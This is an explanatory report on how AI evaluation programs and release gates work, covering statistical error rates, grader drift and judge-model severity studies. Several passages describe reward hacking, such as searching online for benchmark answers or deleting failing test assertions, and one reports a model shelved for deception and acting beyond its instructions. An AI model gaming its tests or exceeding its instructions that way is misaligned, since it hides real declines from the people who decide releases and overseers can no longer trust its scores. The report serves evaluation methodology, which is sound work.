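# Costs and failure modes of AI model evaluation programs: grader drift, false alarms and reward hacking

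## How a model evaluation program works and the ways it can be wrong

An evaluation program is the set of tasks, runs, graders and decision rules that an organisation uses to score AI models over time. Companies that build models score them both before and after release. Each new version of a model, or of the product around it, goes through the same tasks as the previous version, and people use the difference in scores to decide whether to release it, roll it back or keep training. Outside testers run such programs too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reruns public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) on new models and publishes the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the European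 Union.

Evaluation results can affect whether a company releases a model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. An evaluation program can miss a regression, which is a real decline in a model or product compared with its earlier version. It can also raise a false alarm, which is a signal of decline when none has occurred.

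### From a change to a decision

One small change that an evaluation program might test is a new line in a system prompt that asks for shorter answers. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a product sends to its model before the user's words. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had such a line for four days in April 2026, until the company found that it hurt code quality and removed it, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A new model or a new serving stack (the machines and software that answer users' requests) would go through the same evaluation.

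*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen suite of cases that runs automatically whenever the model, its provider, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents changes, or when the document collection gets a major update. The new line would trigger a run. The list doesn't cover a change of serving stack under an unchanged model name, although NAAIMES warns that configuration changes on the provider's side can degrade a model in ways that are hard to detect from aggregate results.

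The suite is a set of tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a transcript as the complete record of a trial. Bug reports and support queues are good sources of tasks. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks enough for a young product, where each change tends to have a large effect, and expects mature products to need more to detect smaller effects. Suites that test what an agent can do should start with a low pass rate. Regression suites check that the agent can still do what it could before, so nearly every task in them should pass.

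The harness is the software and machines that run a model on a task and record what it does. If the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as a browser or a command line, the harness also includes the scaffold, the program that supplies those tools and returns their results to the model. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone shifts scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Technical faults can also interrupt a task. A provider may refuse requests because too many arrive at once, or cut an answer off before the model has finished. If the program counts the missing answer as a failed task, it has recorded a spurious failure, which is a single task that counts as failed for a reason other than the model's work.

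After the grader has marked each answer, the program adds up the marks. If each task has several trials, the team has to decide what counts as passing the task. It can require only one successful trial, which suits a tool whose user keeps the best of several attempts, or it can require every trial to succeed, which suits a customer-service agent that has to work every time. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

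Testers then compare the new score with the current version's score, and the comparison is valid only if nothing except the change differs. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an easier test can raise a score just as a better system can. NAAIMES therefore asks testers to keep the scoring criteria and graders the same in every comparison, but lets prompts and settings vary by model when the aim is to find the most each model can do. Even then, comparing only averages is risky, because gains on some tasks can cancel losses on others. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) compared three versions of a harness for V-JEPA 2, a video model, on the same 506 tests, with the model unchanged. One revision changed the outcome label of 214 tests, but it would have passed a gate that required only that average accuracy not fall.

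The last part of the program is a rule that turns the comparison into a decision. A release gate is a check that a change must pass before it reaches users. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), the system promotes a build when every measure reaches its threshold, rejects it when any measure falls far short (below 70% of the target, for instance), and holds a near miss for engineers to look at. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a small project around a model of four billion parameters, allows accuracy to drop by at most five percentage points on each earlier release's held-out tests and by at most two on a frozen suite of general tasks. It also counts a check that nobody ran as failed, since a check that crashed could otherwise look like one that found no problems.

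Large developers leave more to judgement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed ChatGPT updates at the time. It used automated evaluations as a "proxy" for usefulness, hands-on sessions by experienced staff, safety evaluations that could block a launch, and a trial with a small share of users. People then weighed the results. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update even though some expert testers were uneasy about it, and began withdrawing it three days later.

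### Three kinds of grader

A grader is whatever turns a model's output into a score: a test suite, a person or another model.

A test suite is ordinary code. It runs the program that the model wrote, compares an answer with a stored one, or checks a database for a flight booking. It is fast and cheap, and it normally gives the same output the same mark, so organisations rely on it to check whether a stated condition is met. But the condition itself can be wrong. Anthropic mentions a check that rejected 96.12 because the stored answer was 96.124991, and a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected solution.

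People can judge qualities that are hard to write a test for, such as tone or whether a research summary covers what matters. They also notice faults that nobody thought to test for. Programs calibrate automatic graders against human judgement. But people tire, and experts disagree with one another. People are also slow and expensive, so most programs have them grade only a sample of the outputs.

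A judge model is a language model that grades answers, usually against a rubric (a written marking scheme). Organisations trust judge models to replace human readers on open-ended work when there is too much for a panel to read. NAAIMES makes that trust conditional on comparing the judge's marks with human ones on a representative sample. A judge can agree with humans about which outputs are better and still mark more harshly or leniently than they do, because severity, how harshly a grader scores on average, is separate from how it ranks the outputs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found judge models that tracked human scores equally well but gave the same essays very different marks.

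Grader drift is a change over time in how a grader scores the same outputs. It can happen when a judge model that runs on a provider's servers changes while a program is using it. *Who Drifted* (2026) names two ordinary causes, a new version and a silent update to the judge's prompt or policy. Test suites also drift when someone edits them, and panels of people drift when their members change, but the organisation usually knows about those changes. As a safeguard, the program can keep an anchor set, a fixed set of outputs with frozen human scores, and re-score it on a schedule to see whether the grader has changed.

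### Real declines and signalled declines

Whether a version has really become worse and whether the program signals a decline are separate facts, which gives four cases.

| | Program signals a decline | Program signals no decline |
|---|---|---|
| Version is really worse | Regression caught | Missed regression: the grader became more lenient, the model exploited the scoring, the tasks did not touch the fault, or luck favoured the new version |
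| Version is not worse | False alarm: the grader became harsher, machines or tests failed, or luck went against the new version | Correct pass |

Grader drift can cause both false alarms and missed regressions, because the grader may become harsher or more lenient between the runs of the current version and the candidate. An alarm alone doesn't show whether the model got worse or the grader got harsher, which is the problem *Who Drifted* addresses.

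Spurious failures only lower scores, so they mainly cause false alarms. But they can also hide a real regression. If machines crash during the current version's baseline run, the baseline will be too low and a worse candidate can pass.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Examples in NAAIMES's guide include searching for the benchmark's answers online and removing test assertions that fail. Reward hacking raises scores, so it mainly hides declines. It can also make a new version look better when it is only no worse. The table has no cell for this error because the gate is right to pass the new version, but the team then continues training in a direction that has improved only the score. Occasionally, reward hacking leads to a false alarm. If the current version gets part of its score from a loophole and the next version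 does the task as intended, the score falls and the program flags a better model as worse.

A faulty server in the test environment can cause a false alarm by making a sound model look worse. If the fault is on a server that only users reach, the test score doesn't change and the evaluation misses the problem.

### A gate with 500 tasks

Suppose a release gate has 500 tasks, each graded pass or fail. This is a realistic size, the same as SWE-bench Verified. The current version passes 400 tasks, or 80%, so one percentage point is five tasks. Each candidate attempts every task once, with the same harness and grader, and the gate compares its pass rate with the current version's. An 80% pass rate is lower than Anthropic would want for a pure regression suite. It leaves room to measure gains as well as losses, but the score varies more by chance than it would if nearly every task passed.

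Now the candidate with the short-answer prompt passes 390 tasks, or 78%. Any of four things could have produced this score, and the gate receives the same number in each case. The new line may have made the work worse. The candidate may have been unlucky, since a model's output varies from run to run and this alone can move such a score by a point or two. Machines may have crashed on ten tasks that the model would have passed, which takes a crash rate of only 2.5% among 400 such tasks. Or the grader may have become slightly harsher since it marked the current version.

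A reassuring result can be just as ambiguous. Suppose another candidate passes 400 tasks, the same number as the current version, but does the intended work on only 380 and uses a trick to pass the tests on the other 20. If the current version earned all its passes, performance has fallen by four points, but the gate records no change. Sensitivity, which statisticians call power, is the probability that a check detects a regression of a stated size. Adding tasks raises sensitivity by reducing the effect of luck on the score. It doesn't correct for a lenient grader or a model that has found a trick, because those errors grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

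### Scores for decisions and scores for publicity

A two-point error hardly matters when a developer announces that a new model passes 80% of a benchmark, but it can reverse the decision at a release gate, where the two versions of a product being compared may differ by two points or less. For an announcement, the developer can also choose the scaffold and settings that suit its model best, whereas a gate has to use the configuration that users will get. A gate also runs again for every change, so an error that is rare on any one run occurs regularly over a year.

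Mullen and Gunderman (2026), two Google engineers, similarly write in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* that an evaluation suite exists mainly to give confidence that a new prompt, tool or model has not made an agent worse overall, and only secondarily to celebrate a 2% gain. Because single runs are noisy, they advise against blocking changes on them and prefer to track pass rates over batches. This spares developers false alarms, but a trend takes time to become visible, and a regression can reach users in the meantime.

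In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the United States standards agency, expects evaluation reports to inform decisions about buying and deploying AI systems, so a figure from an advertisement becomes a decision score once a buyer relies on it, whoever published it. The buyer may then need a different measure, depending on its purpose. NAAIMES gives the example of a hiring application, where one firm's priority is not to miss strong candidates and another wants to filter out unqualified ones.

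### Kinds of evidence

Statistical theory gives a gate's error rates from the number of tasks and the amount of random variation. These rates are exact if the theory's assumptions hold. One common assumption is that tasks fail independently, which is false when several tasks run short of memory on the same machine.

A controlled experiment can keep the answers the same and change only the grader, so any systematic shift in the scores must come from the grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) is based on 14,882 calls to judge models, and the prompts and analysis code for each stage were frozen before the first call. Such experiments show what caused a shift only for the judges and texts tested. How often companies' own graders shift in the same way is still unknown.

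In an audit, people recheck tasks and graders by hand. According to Anthropic, METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a stated score while the grader required them to exceed it. Auditors can count the faults in one suite, but if they start with suspicious tasks, they will find a higher fault rate than the whole suite has.

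Reading the transcripts of evaluation runs shows how models got their scores, including cheating that the grader rewarded. Counts of cheating made this way leave out any the reader didn't recognise. If a second model reads the transcripts, the counts may also include runs without cheating, so NAAIMES recommends checking the model's labels against human ones.

Incident reports are the closest evidence on whether evaluation programs miss real declines in quality. For example, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September of that year. Companies write these reports about themselves, generally after users have complained. Regressions that nobody noticed go unreported, and there is no count of all the changes that went through the same checks, so the published cases can't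 show how often the checks miss a decline.

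## How often a check raises a false alarm or misses a real decline

Even with a perfect grader and machines that never crash, the 500-task gate will block some sound versions and pass some worse ones, because every score depends partly on chance.

### The standard error of one score

Count a passed task as 1 and a failed task as 0. If a version would pass a share p of all the tasks that could have been in the suite, a single result has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p). The pass rate is the average of n such results. If the results are independent, its variance is p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one:

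standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a version with a true pass rate of 80% and a sample of 500, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points. About 95% of its measured scores will therefore fall within 1.96 standard errors of 80%, between 76.5% and 83.5%.

The formula treats the 500 tasks as a random sample. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats an eval's questions as drawn from a much larger, unseen population, because testers want to measure a skill rather than performance on one particular list. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) splits the resulting error into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Rerunning the same 500 tasks reveals only the prediction noise. Both kinds matter for a release gate because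 its tasks stand in for what users will ask.

### Different tasks for each version

If the current version and the candidate attempt different sets of 500 tasks, the sampling errors in their scores are independent, so the variances add. The difference between the two scores then has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points.

Suppose the team accepts a false alarm for 5% of the candidates that are exactly as good as the current version. A one-sided test, which checks only for declines, then raises an alarm when the candidate scores at least 1.645 standard errors lower than the current version (4.2 points here). A candidate that is truly 3 points worse must score another 1.2 points lower by chance to trigger the alarm. This happens about 32% of the time, so the gate misses about two out of three such regressions.

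To reach a sensitivity of 80%, the true drop δ has to be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors, since a normally distributed score stays above a point 0.842 standard errors below its mean 80% of the time. Solving for the number of tasks gives

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p)/δ²

Detecting a 3-point drop takes 6.18 × 0.32/0.0009, or about 2,200 tasks per version. Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many. These figures use the variance of an 80% pass rate for both versions. Using the candidate's own 77% pass rate for its variance changes the sensitivity to 31% and the number of tasks to about 2,300.

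### The same tasks for both versions

Most gates give both versions the same tasks, so the analysis should compare their results task by task. Only tasks that one version passes and the other fails help show which is better. The difference per task is −1, 0 or +1. If d is the share of tasks with different results and δ is the mean difference, the variance per task is d − δ², and the standard error of the difference between the scores over n tasks is √((d − δ²)/n). The corresponding test for pass-or-fail results is McNemar's test.

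If results differ on 10% of the 500 tasks, or about 50, a candidate that is 3 points worse does worse on 32 or 33 of these on average and better on 17 or 18, for a net loss of 15. The alarm goes off at a net loss of 12. The measured drop has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the gate detects a 3-point decline about 69% of the time.

| Design of the 500-task comparison | Standard error of the difference | Sensitivity to a 3-point drop | Tasks needed for 80% sensitivity |
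|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each version | 2.5 points | 32% | 2,200 per version |
| Same tasks, results differ on 16% | 1.8 points | 51% | 1,100 |
| Same tasks, results differ on 10% | 1.4 points | 69% | 680 |
| Same tasks, results differ on 5% | 1.0 point | 92% | 340 |

The candidate with the short-answer prompt passed 390 tasks and the current version passed 400, a gap too small to set off a 5% alarm under the first three designs. If the two versions were tested on different tasks, a candidate that was no worse would still fall at least 10 tasks short about 21% of the time. If they were tested on the same tasks and their results differed on 10% of them, this would happen about 8% of the time.

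A 10% disagreement rate is probably too low. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. At an 80% pass rate, this means that results differ on about 16% of tasks, which lowers the sensitivity to 51%. Two versions of one product may differ less than two models do, but random variation makes some results differ even when nothing has changed. The repeated runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus imply that two runs of the same coding agent differ on roughly 5% to 32% of tasks, though those agents passed far fewer than 80%. A team can estimate its own minimum disagreement rate by running the current version twice.

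Averaging repeated attempts at each task reduces the noise from a model's varying answers, but not the data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, the probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two attempts per question cut the variance of a single model's score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Pairing, which compares two versions task by task, reduces the data noise because the same tasks tend to be hard for both, so combining it with repeated attempts reduces both kinds of noise. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaged attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

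A team needs to check published sample-size figures before relying on them. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference with a two-sided 5% test and 80% sensitivity takes 969 questions, and advises that new evaluations have at least 1,000. The example gives each model's scores a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, so the variance of the difference should be 1/12, not the paper's 1/9, and the required number is about 730. But the example also assumes no prediction noise, so 1,000 questions is not a generous recommendation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes a more serious mistake. Three of five common formulas and calculators return a figure for unpaired samples, which users may then scale down for the correlation between the models, and this gives only half the number of tasks needed. Telling 65% from 60% at a correlation of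 0.30 takes 1,028 tasks, but the shortcut gives 515.

Few benchmarks report the smallest gap between systems that they can detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with 322 test items in twelve languages, calculates that it can detect a gap of 3.6 points among its top five fine-tuned systems at a stricter 1% significance level, but those systems are at most 2.8 points apart. Each language has only about 26 items. If two systems disagree on a quarter of them, their scores can differ by at most 25 points, but a gap would have to be 34 points to be detected, so *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems by language. Kotawala applied a similar check, at the 5% level, to 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. Every gap of 2 points or less was too small to detect with 80% sensitivity, and every gap above 5 points was large enough.

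### Related tasks, small suites and understated errors

All of this assumes that tasks are independent, but suites often contain groups of related tasks, such as ten bugs from the same code repository. A version that does badly on one is likely to do badly on the others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, the same loss of precision as discarding about eight out of nine questions.

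A rough correction for grouped tasks multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks in a group and r is the correlation of the differences within it. If the 500 tasks come in groups of ten and r is only 0.1, the variance nearly doubles. The gate is then only as precise as one with about 263 independent tasks, and its paired sensitivity falls from 69% to 46%. The effect can be much larger when one version's advantage lies in a few subjects. Kotawala compared the fourth and fifth models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, which were 6.6 points apart. Detecting that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 when they are grouped into 14 subjects, which is more than the 12,032 in the benchmark.

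The normal curve behind these calculations fits small suites badly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true pass rates and found that nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The error is most obvious in regression suites, where nearly every task should pass. If a version passes all 50 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the paper's recommended alternatives, runs from about 93% to 100%, so the version's true failure rate could still be as high as one task in fourteen. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately set no minimum suite size above which the normal curve is safe to use.

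A suite of 500 tasks still has some of this problem, because a paired test uses only the 50 or so tasks whose results differ. With exactly 50, a net loss of 12 means 31 losses and 19 gains, and an unchanged version would do at least that badly 5.9% of the time. An exact test would not flag a decline until there were 32 losses and 18 gains. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 tasks, exact tests were about 3 percentage points less sensitive than the usual approximation.

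Real programs may raise more false alarms than their formulas suggest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a check designed for 5% false alarms would raise them for 16% to 26% of sound versions. *A Calibrated Instrument* therefore includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. A gate can run the same test by comparing the current version with itself. If it raises an alarm much more than 5% of the time, the standard error is wrong.

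Neither a null test with one grader nor any of these formulas can reveal a constant bias in that grader. *Skewed Score*, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates such biases together with the evaluated model's performance, using one statistical model that includes the grader and features of the answer, such as its length.

### How many alarms are false

With a 5% false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are false depends on how many of the tested changes are harmful. Suppose a team tests 100 changes in a year, of which 10 cause a 3-point drop and 90 do no harm. (The 10 is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it.) The gate that uses different tasks for each version catches about 3 of the harmful changes and misses about 7. It also raises 4 or 5 false alarms (5% of 90), so nearly 60% of its alarms are false.

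The paired gate with 10% disagreement catches about 7 of the 10 harmful changes, misses 3, and raises about 5 false alarms, so about 40% of its alarms are false. If only 2 of the 100 changes were harmful, the same gate's share of false alarms would rise to nearly 80%. Engineers who repeatedly investigate false alarms may start to ignore all alarms, and the program would then miss real declines that the gate had detected.

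Passing the weaker gate gives little reassurance that a change is harmless. Before the test, a change had a 10% chance of being harmful. After it passes the weaker gate, the chance is still about 7%, since 7 of the 92 changes that pass are harmful. After it passes the paired gate, the chance is 3.5%.

A tolerance set in points, such as the two and five points in *The Frontier Must Grow*, implicitly makes the same trade between false alarms and missed declines. On the 500-task paired gate with 10% disagreement, a two-point tolerance would stop about 7% of unchanged versions and catch 74% of 3-point drops. A five-point tolerance would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would catch only 7% of those drops. The strictest rule, that the score must not fall at all, would catch 98% of them but stop nearly half of all unchanged versions. The best rule depends on the costs of a missed regression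 and a false alarm.

A team can also require evidence that a candidate is not worse by more than a stated margin before releasing it. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) applies such a margin in both directions, treating two models as equivalent once there is enough evidence that they are within 2 points of each other. With a 3-point margin and a 5% error rate, the 500-task paired gate would release only candidates with a net loss of at most three tasks. Of the 10 harmful changes in the example, it would let through about one every two years, but it would also hold back 28 of the 90 harmless ones, because 500 tasks are too few to show that those changes are within the margin. This may be acceptable for a change that could do serious damage, but most teams would find it intolerable for a new line in a prompt.

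### Many suites and repeated looks

Programs rarely depend on a single score. If a team runs 20 independent suites, each with a 5% false alarm rate, an unchanged version has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of causing at least one false alarm. When suites share tasks or machines, their false alarms tend to occur together, which usually lowers the chance of getting any but makes several at once more likely.

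The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the suites, so each uses a threshold of 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but if a regression affects only one suite, that suite's sensitivity to a 3-point drop falls from 69% to about 25%. A less strict method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms instead of the chance of having any. Alternatively, the team can name one suite as decisive in advance and use the others to help explain its result. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, suggested this for trials that measure several outcomes for each patient.

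Comparing several candidates at once also increases the number of tests. When *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) corrected a public ranking of nine models for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were no longer significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) offers a single statistical model for comparing any number of versions on the same questions. With only two versions, it reproduces Miller's paired and clustered formulas.

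False alarms also become more likely within a single run if someone checks the score as results come in and stops when it looks bad. The running difference fluctuates by chance, and each look is another opportunity for it to be past the threshold. Pocock calculated that, for a two-sided 5% test on two equally good treatments, the chance of a false finding is 8% with two looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Ten separate experiments would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false finding. The chance is lower for ten looks at one experiment because each look includes the earlier data, but with an unlimited number of looks a false finding becomes certain.

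A dashboard that updates after every 50 tasks gives the team ten looks at a 500-task run, and each look can raise a false alarm. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows this happening on a commercial website-testing platform, where a comparison of two identical pages crossed the 95% confidence threshold while it was running. Pocock's method fixes the number of looks in advance and uses a stricter significance level, about 1% for ten looks. Other tests remain valid however often the team looks, but they needed about twice as many questions on Kotawala's MMLU-Pro data.

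## Experiments that change the grader while the answers stay the same

The error rates above assume that the grader marks both versions in the same way. Researchers test this by scoring a saved set of answers with one grader, then scoring the same answers with another grader or a newer version of the first. A shift in the scores is evidence that the grading changed only if it is larger than the variation when one grader scores the same answers more than once.

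### How much a judge model disagrees with itself

A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 1 which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's own majority verdict on that question. Most of this disagreement came from a minority of questions. The rate was 6% or less for at least half of the questions, but above 20% for eight questions per model. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality, which made the comparisons hard. The order of the answers also varied between trials, so some of the disagreement reflects a preference for whichever answer came first.

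A grader can give different verdicts on the same answer even at temperature 0, where it should always choose the most probable next word. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested the grader in a safety-evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool set no temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1, and verdicts on some borderline items disagreed up to about half the time over 20 identical runs. At temperature 0, one or two of seven borderline items still switched between pass and fail. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting. *Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found that a lower temperature made GPT-4o and Gemini more consistent but had little or inconsistent effect on Anthropic's models.

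Some judges vary much more than others when they regrade the same answers. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) regraded 23 students' unchanged programming notebooks five times. GPT-4.1, which can run at temperature 0, gave 65% of the students the same total every time. GPT-5, which can't, did so for only 13%, and one student's total varied by 5 points. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had judges score the same MT-Bench conversations three times and measured each judge's agreement with itself on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is the usual standard. Llama 3.1 reached 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 0.51. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found judges with self-agreement above 0.95 at temperature 0. High self-agreement doesn't make a judge accurate, since one that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. Two of these highly consistent judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini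 2.5 Flash, strongly favoured answers in one position.

Random variation in the grader mostly makes a gate less sensitive. Suppose the grader of the 500-task gate gives a random 3% of outputs the opposite mark each time it runs. The results of the two versions then differ on about 15% of tasks instead of 10%, and sensitivity to a 3-point drop falls from 69% to about 50%. A change in the grader's severity can instead cause false alarms. If a new judge fails 15 more of the 500 outputs than the old judge would have, an unchanged candidate appears to have lost 3 points, and the gate raises a false alarm about 69% of the time.

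Scores also tend to vary more between judges than between repeated runs of one judge. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation between three judges was two to four times that of a single judge over ten runs.

### Twelve judges on the same essays

The most detailed measurement of severity comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 study by an independent researcher. Twelve judge models from four providers scored 2,377 student essays at least three times each. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam, which awards up to 1,000 points. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had marked every essay. The study was pre-registered, meaning its hypotheses and analysis were fixed before data collection.

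Every judge read the same Portuguese essays with the same rubric, but their average marks ranged from 30 points above the human scores (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below them (Claude Sonnet 4.6), a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the judges' average marks were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained people differed by about 1%. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, and after allowing for this, the judges' spread was still 8 to 15 times the human one.

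The Portuguese human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked each essay, so they are a weak basis for saying that a judge is too harsh. The differences between the judges' scores don't depend on these human scores.

Despite these differences, the judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between .47 and .56. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 both had a correlation of .53, yet their average marks were 149 points apart. The formula for the correlation between human scores x and judge scores y shows why:

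r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation r depends only on each score's distance from that grader's own average, x̄ or ȳ. If a judge takes 200 points off every essay, its average also falls by 200, so the distances and r don't change. Suppose people give three essays 400, 600 and 800 points. A judge that gives 420, 620 and 820 and a judge that gives 220, 420 and 620 both have a correlation of 1 with the human scores. But with a pass mark of 600, the first judge passes two essays and the second passes one.

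When essays are graded against a pass mark, a severe judge can fail many that passed by the human score. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed by the human score but failed when Nova Lite was the judge.

### What changed between versions

The study also compared five pairs of older and newer judges. In the table, a minus sign in the middle column means the newer judge was harsher. The last column uses quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

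| Change of judge | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 | Change in agreement with human scores (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +.025 to +.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −.128 to −.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −.021 to −.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +.122 to +.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −.013 to +.030 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, even after correcting for testing several pairs. The shifts went in different directions, and Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability would have recorded a decline of 133 points.

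The data refuted the study's prediction of "silent drift", in which severity changes while agreement with human scores stays the same. No pair met the study's standard for unchanged agreement, and in four of the five agreement clearly moved. Kappa compares the actual scores, so unlike a correlation it changes when a judge moves away from the human level. But the Llama result suggests that a shift could go unnoticed if the old and new judges are about equally far from the human scores, on opposite sides. Llama 3.3 marked 30 points above the human scores and Llama 4 marked 40 below, so agreement hardly moved even though the average fell by 71 points.

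Another test measured whether correcting for severity would change which judge agreed best with people. The correction produced 16 reversals in the ranking, but the largest was .029. Chance could have produced one of .107, so the study could not have detected real effects smaller than that. Severity clearly matters for a pass mark, but the study didn't show that it matters for choosing a judge.

Two further predictions did badly. Averaging three scores made a judge steadier, but even the best judge was more accurate than a second trained person on only one of the four sets of English essays. The study also looked for a halo effect, in which a general impression of an essay influences its separate sub-scores. The planned comparison narrowly suggested that judge models were more prone to this than people. A follow-up in which judges and people scored the same essays on the same traits gave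 the opposite result, and the study leaves the question open.

This is a single-author preprint about essays. Nobody independent has confirmed when the hypotheses were fixed, because the record was in the author's own files until after data collection. All the judges ran on one commercial platform, Amazon Bedrock, so a shift could come from the new model or from the software and machines that serve it. The effect is the same for a Bedrock customer either way, but another platform might show a different shift for the same two models.

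### Replacing one judge with another

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* removed most of that uncertainty by using open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and keep unchanged. Old and new versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral scored the same machine-learning research proposals. The paper describes a judge's score for a proposal x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) stands for the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight given to each, b for a constant offset, and g for the step that turns the total into a score. A new version of the judge can change any of these. A different b raises or lowers every proposal's total by the same amount. Different weights change the order of the proposals. If g becomes too flat, nearly all proposals get the same score.

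The three replacement graders changed the scores in different ways. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma's average score barely changed, but it marked weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher than the old version. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each one and, when asked only to list defects, found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It did not have this scoring problem on 48 code reviews.

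Such changes matter when a program uses the judge to select the best outputs. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the old judge's top 30% dropped out of the top 30% under the new judge. Running the old judge again would also have displaced some proposals, but switching to the new judge displaced 12 to 35 percentage points more.

The old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma apparently turn the same information into scores differently. To test whether the gap between versions came from the newer ones having more knowledge of the subject, the researchers gave both versions the same facts about each proposal. The gap hardly changed, and irrelevant facts affected the scores about as much as relevant ones. Newer judges are also not always harsher, contrary to a common belief. GPT-5.5 was harsher than GPT-5.4, but the new Qwen was more lenient than the old one.

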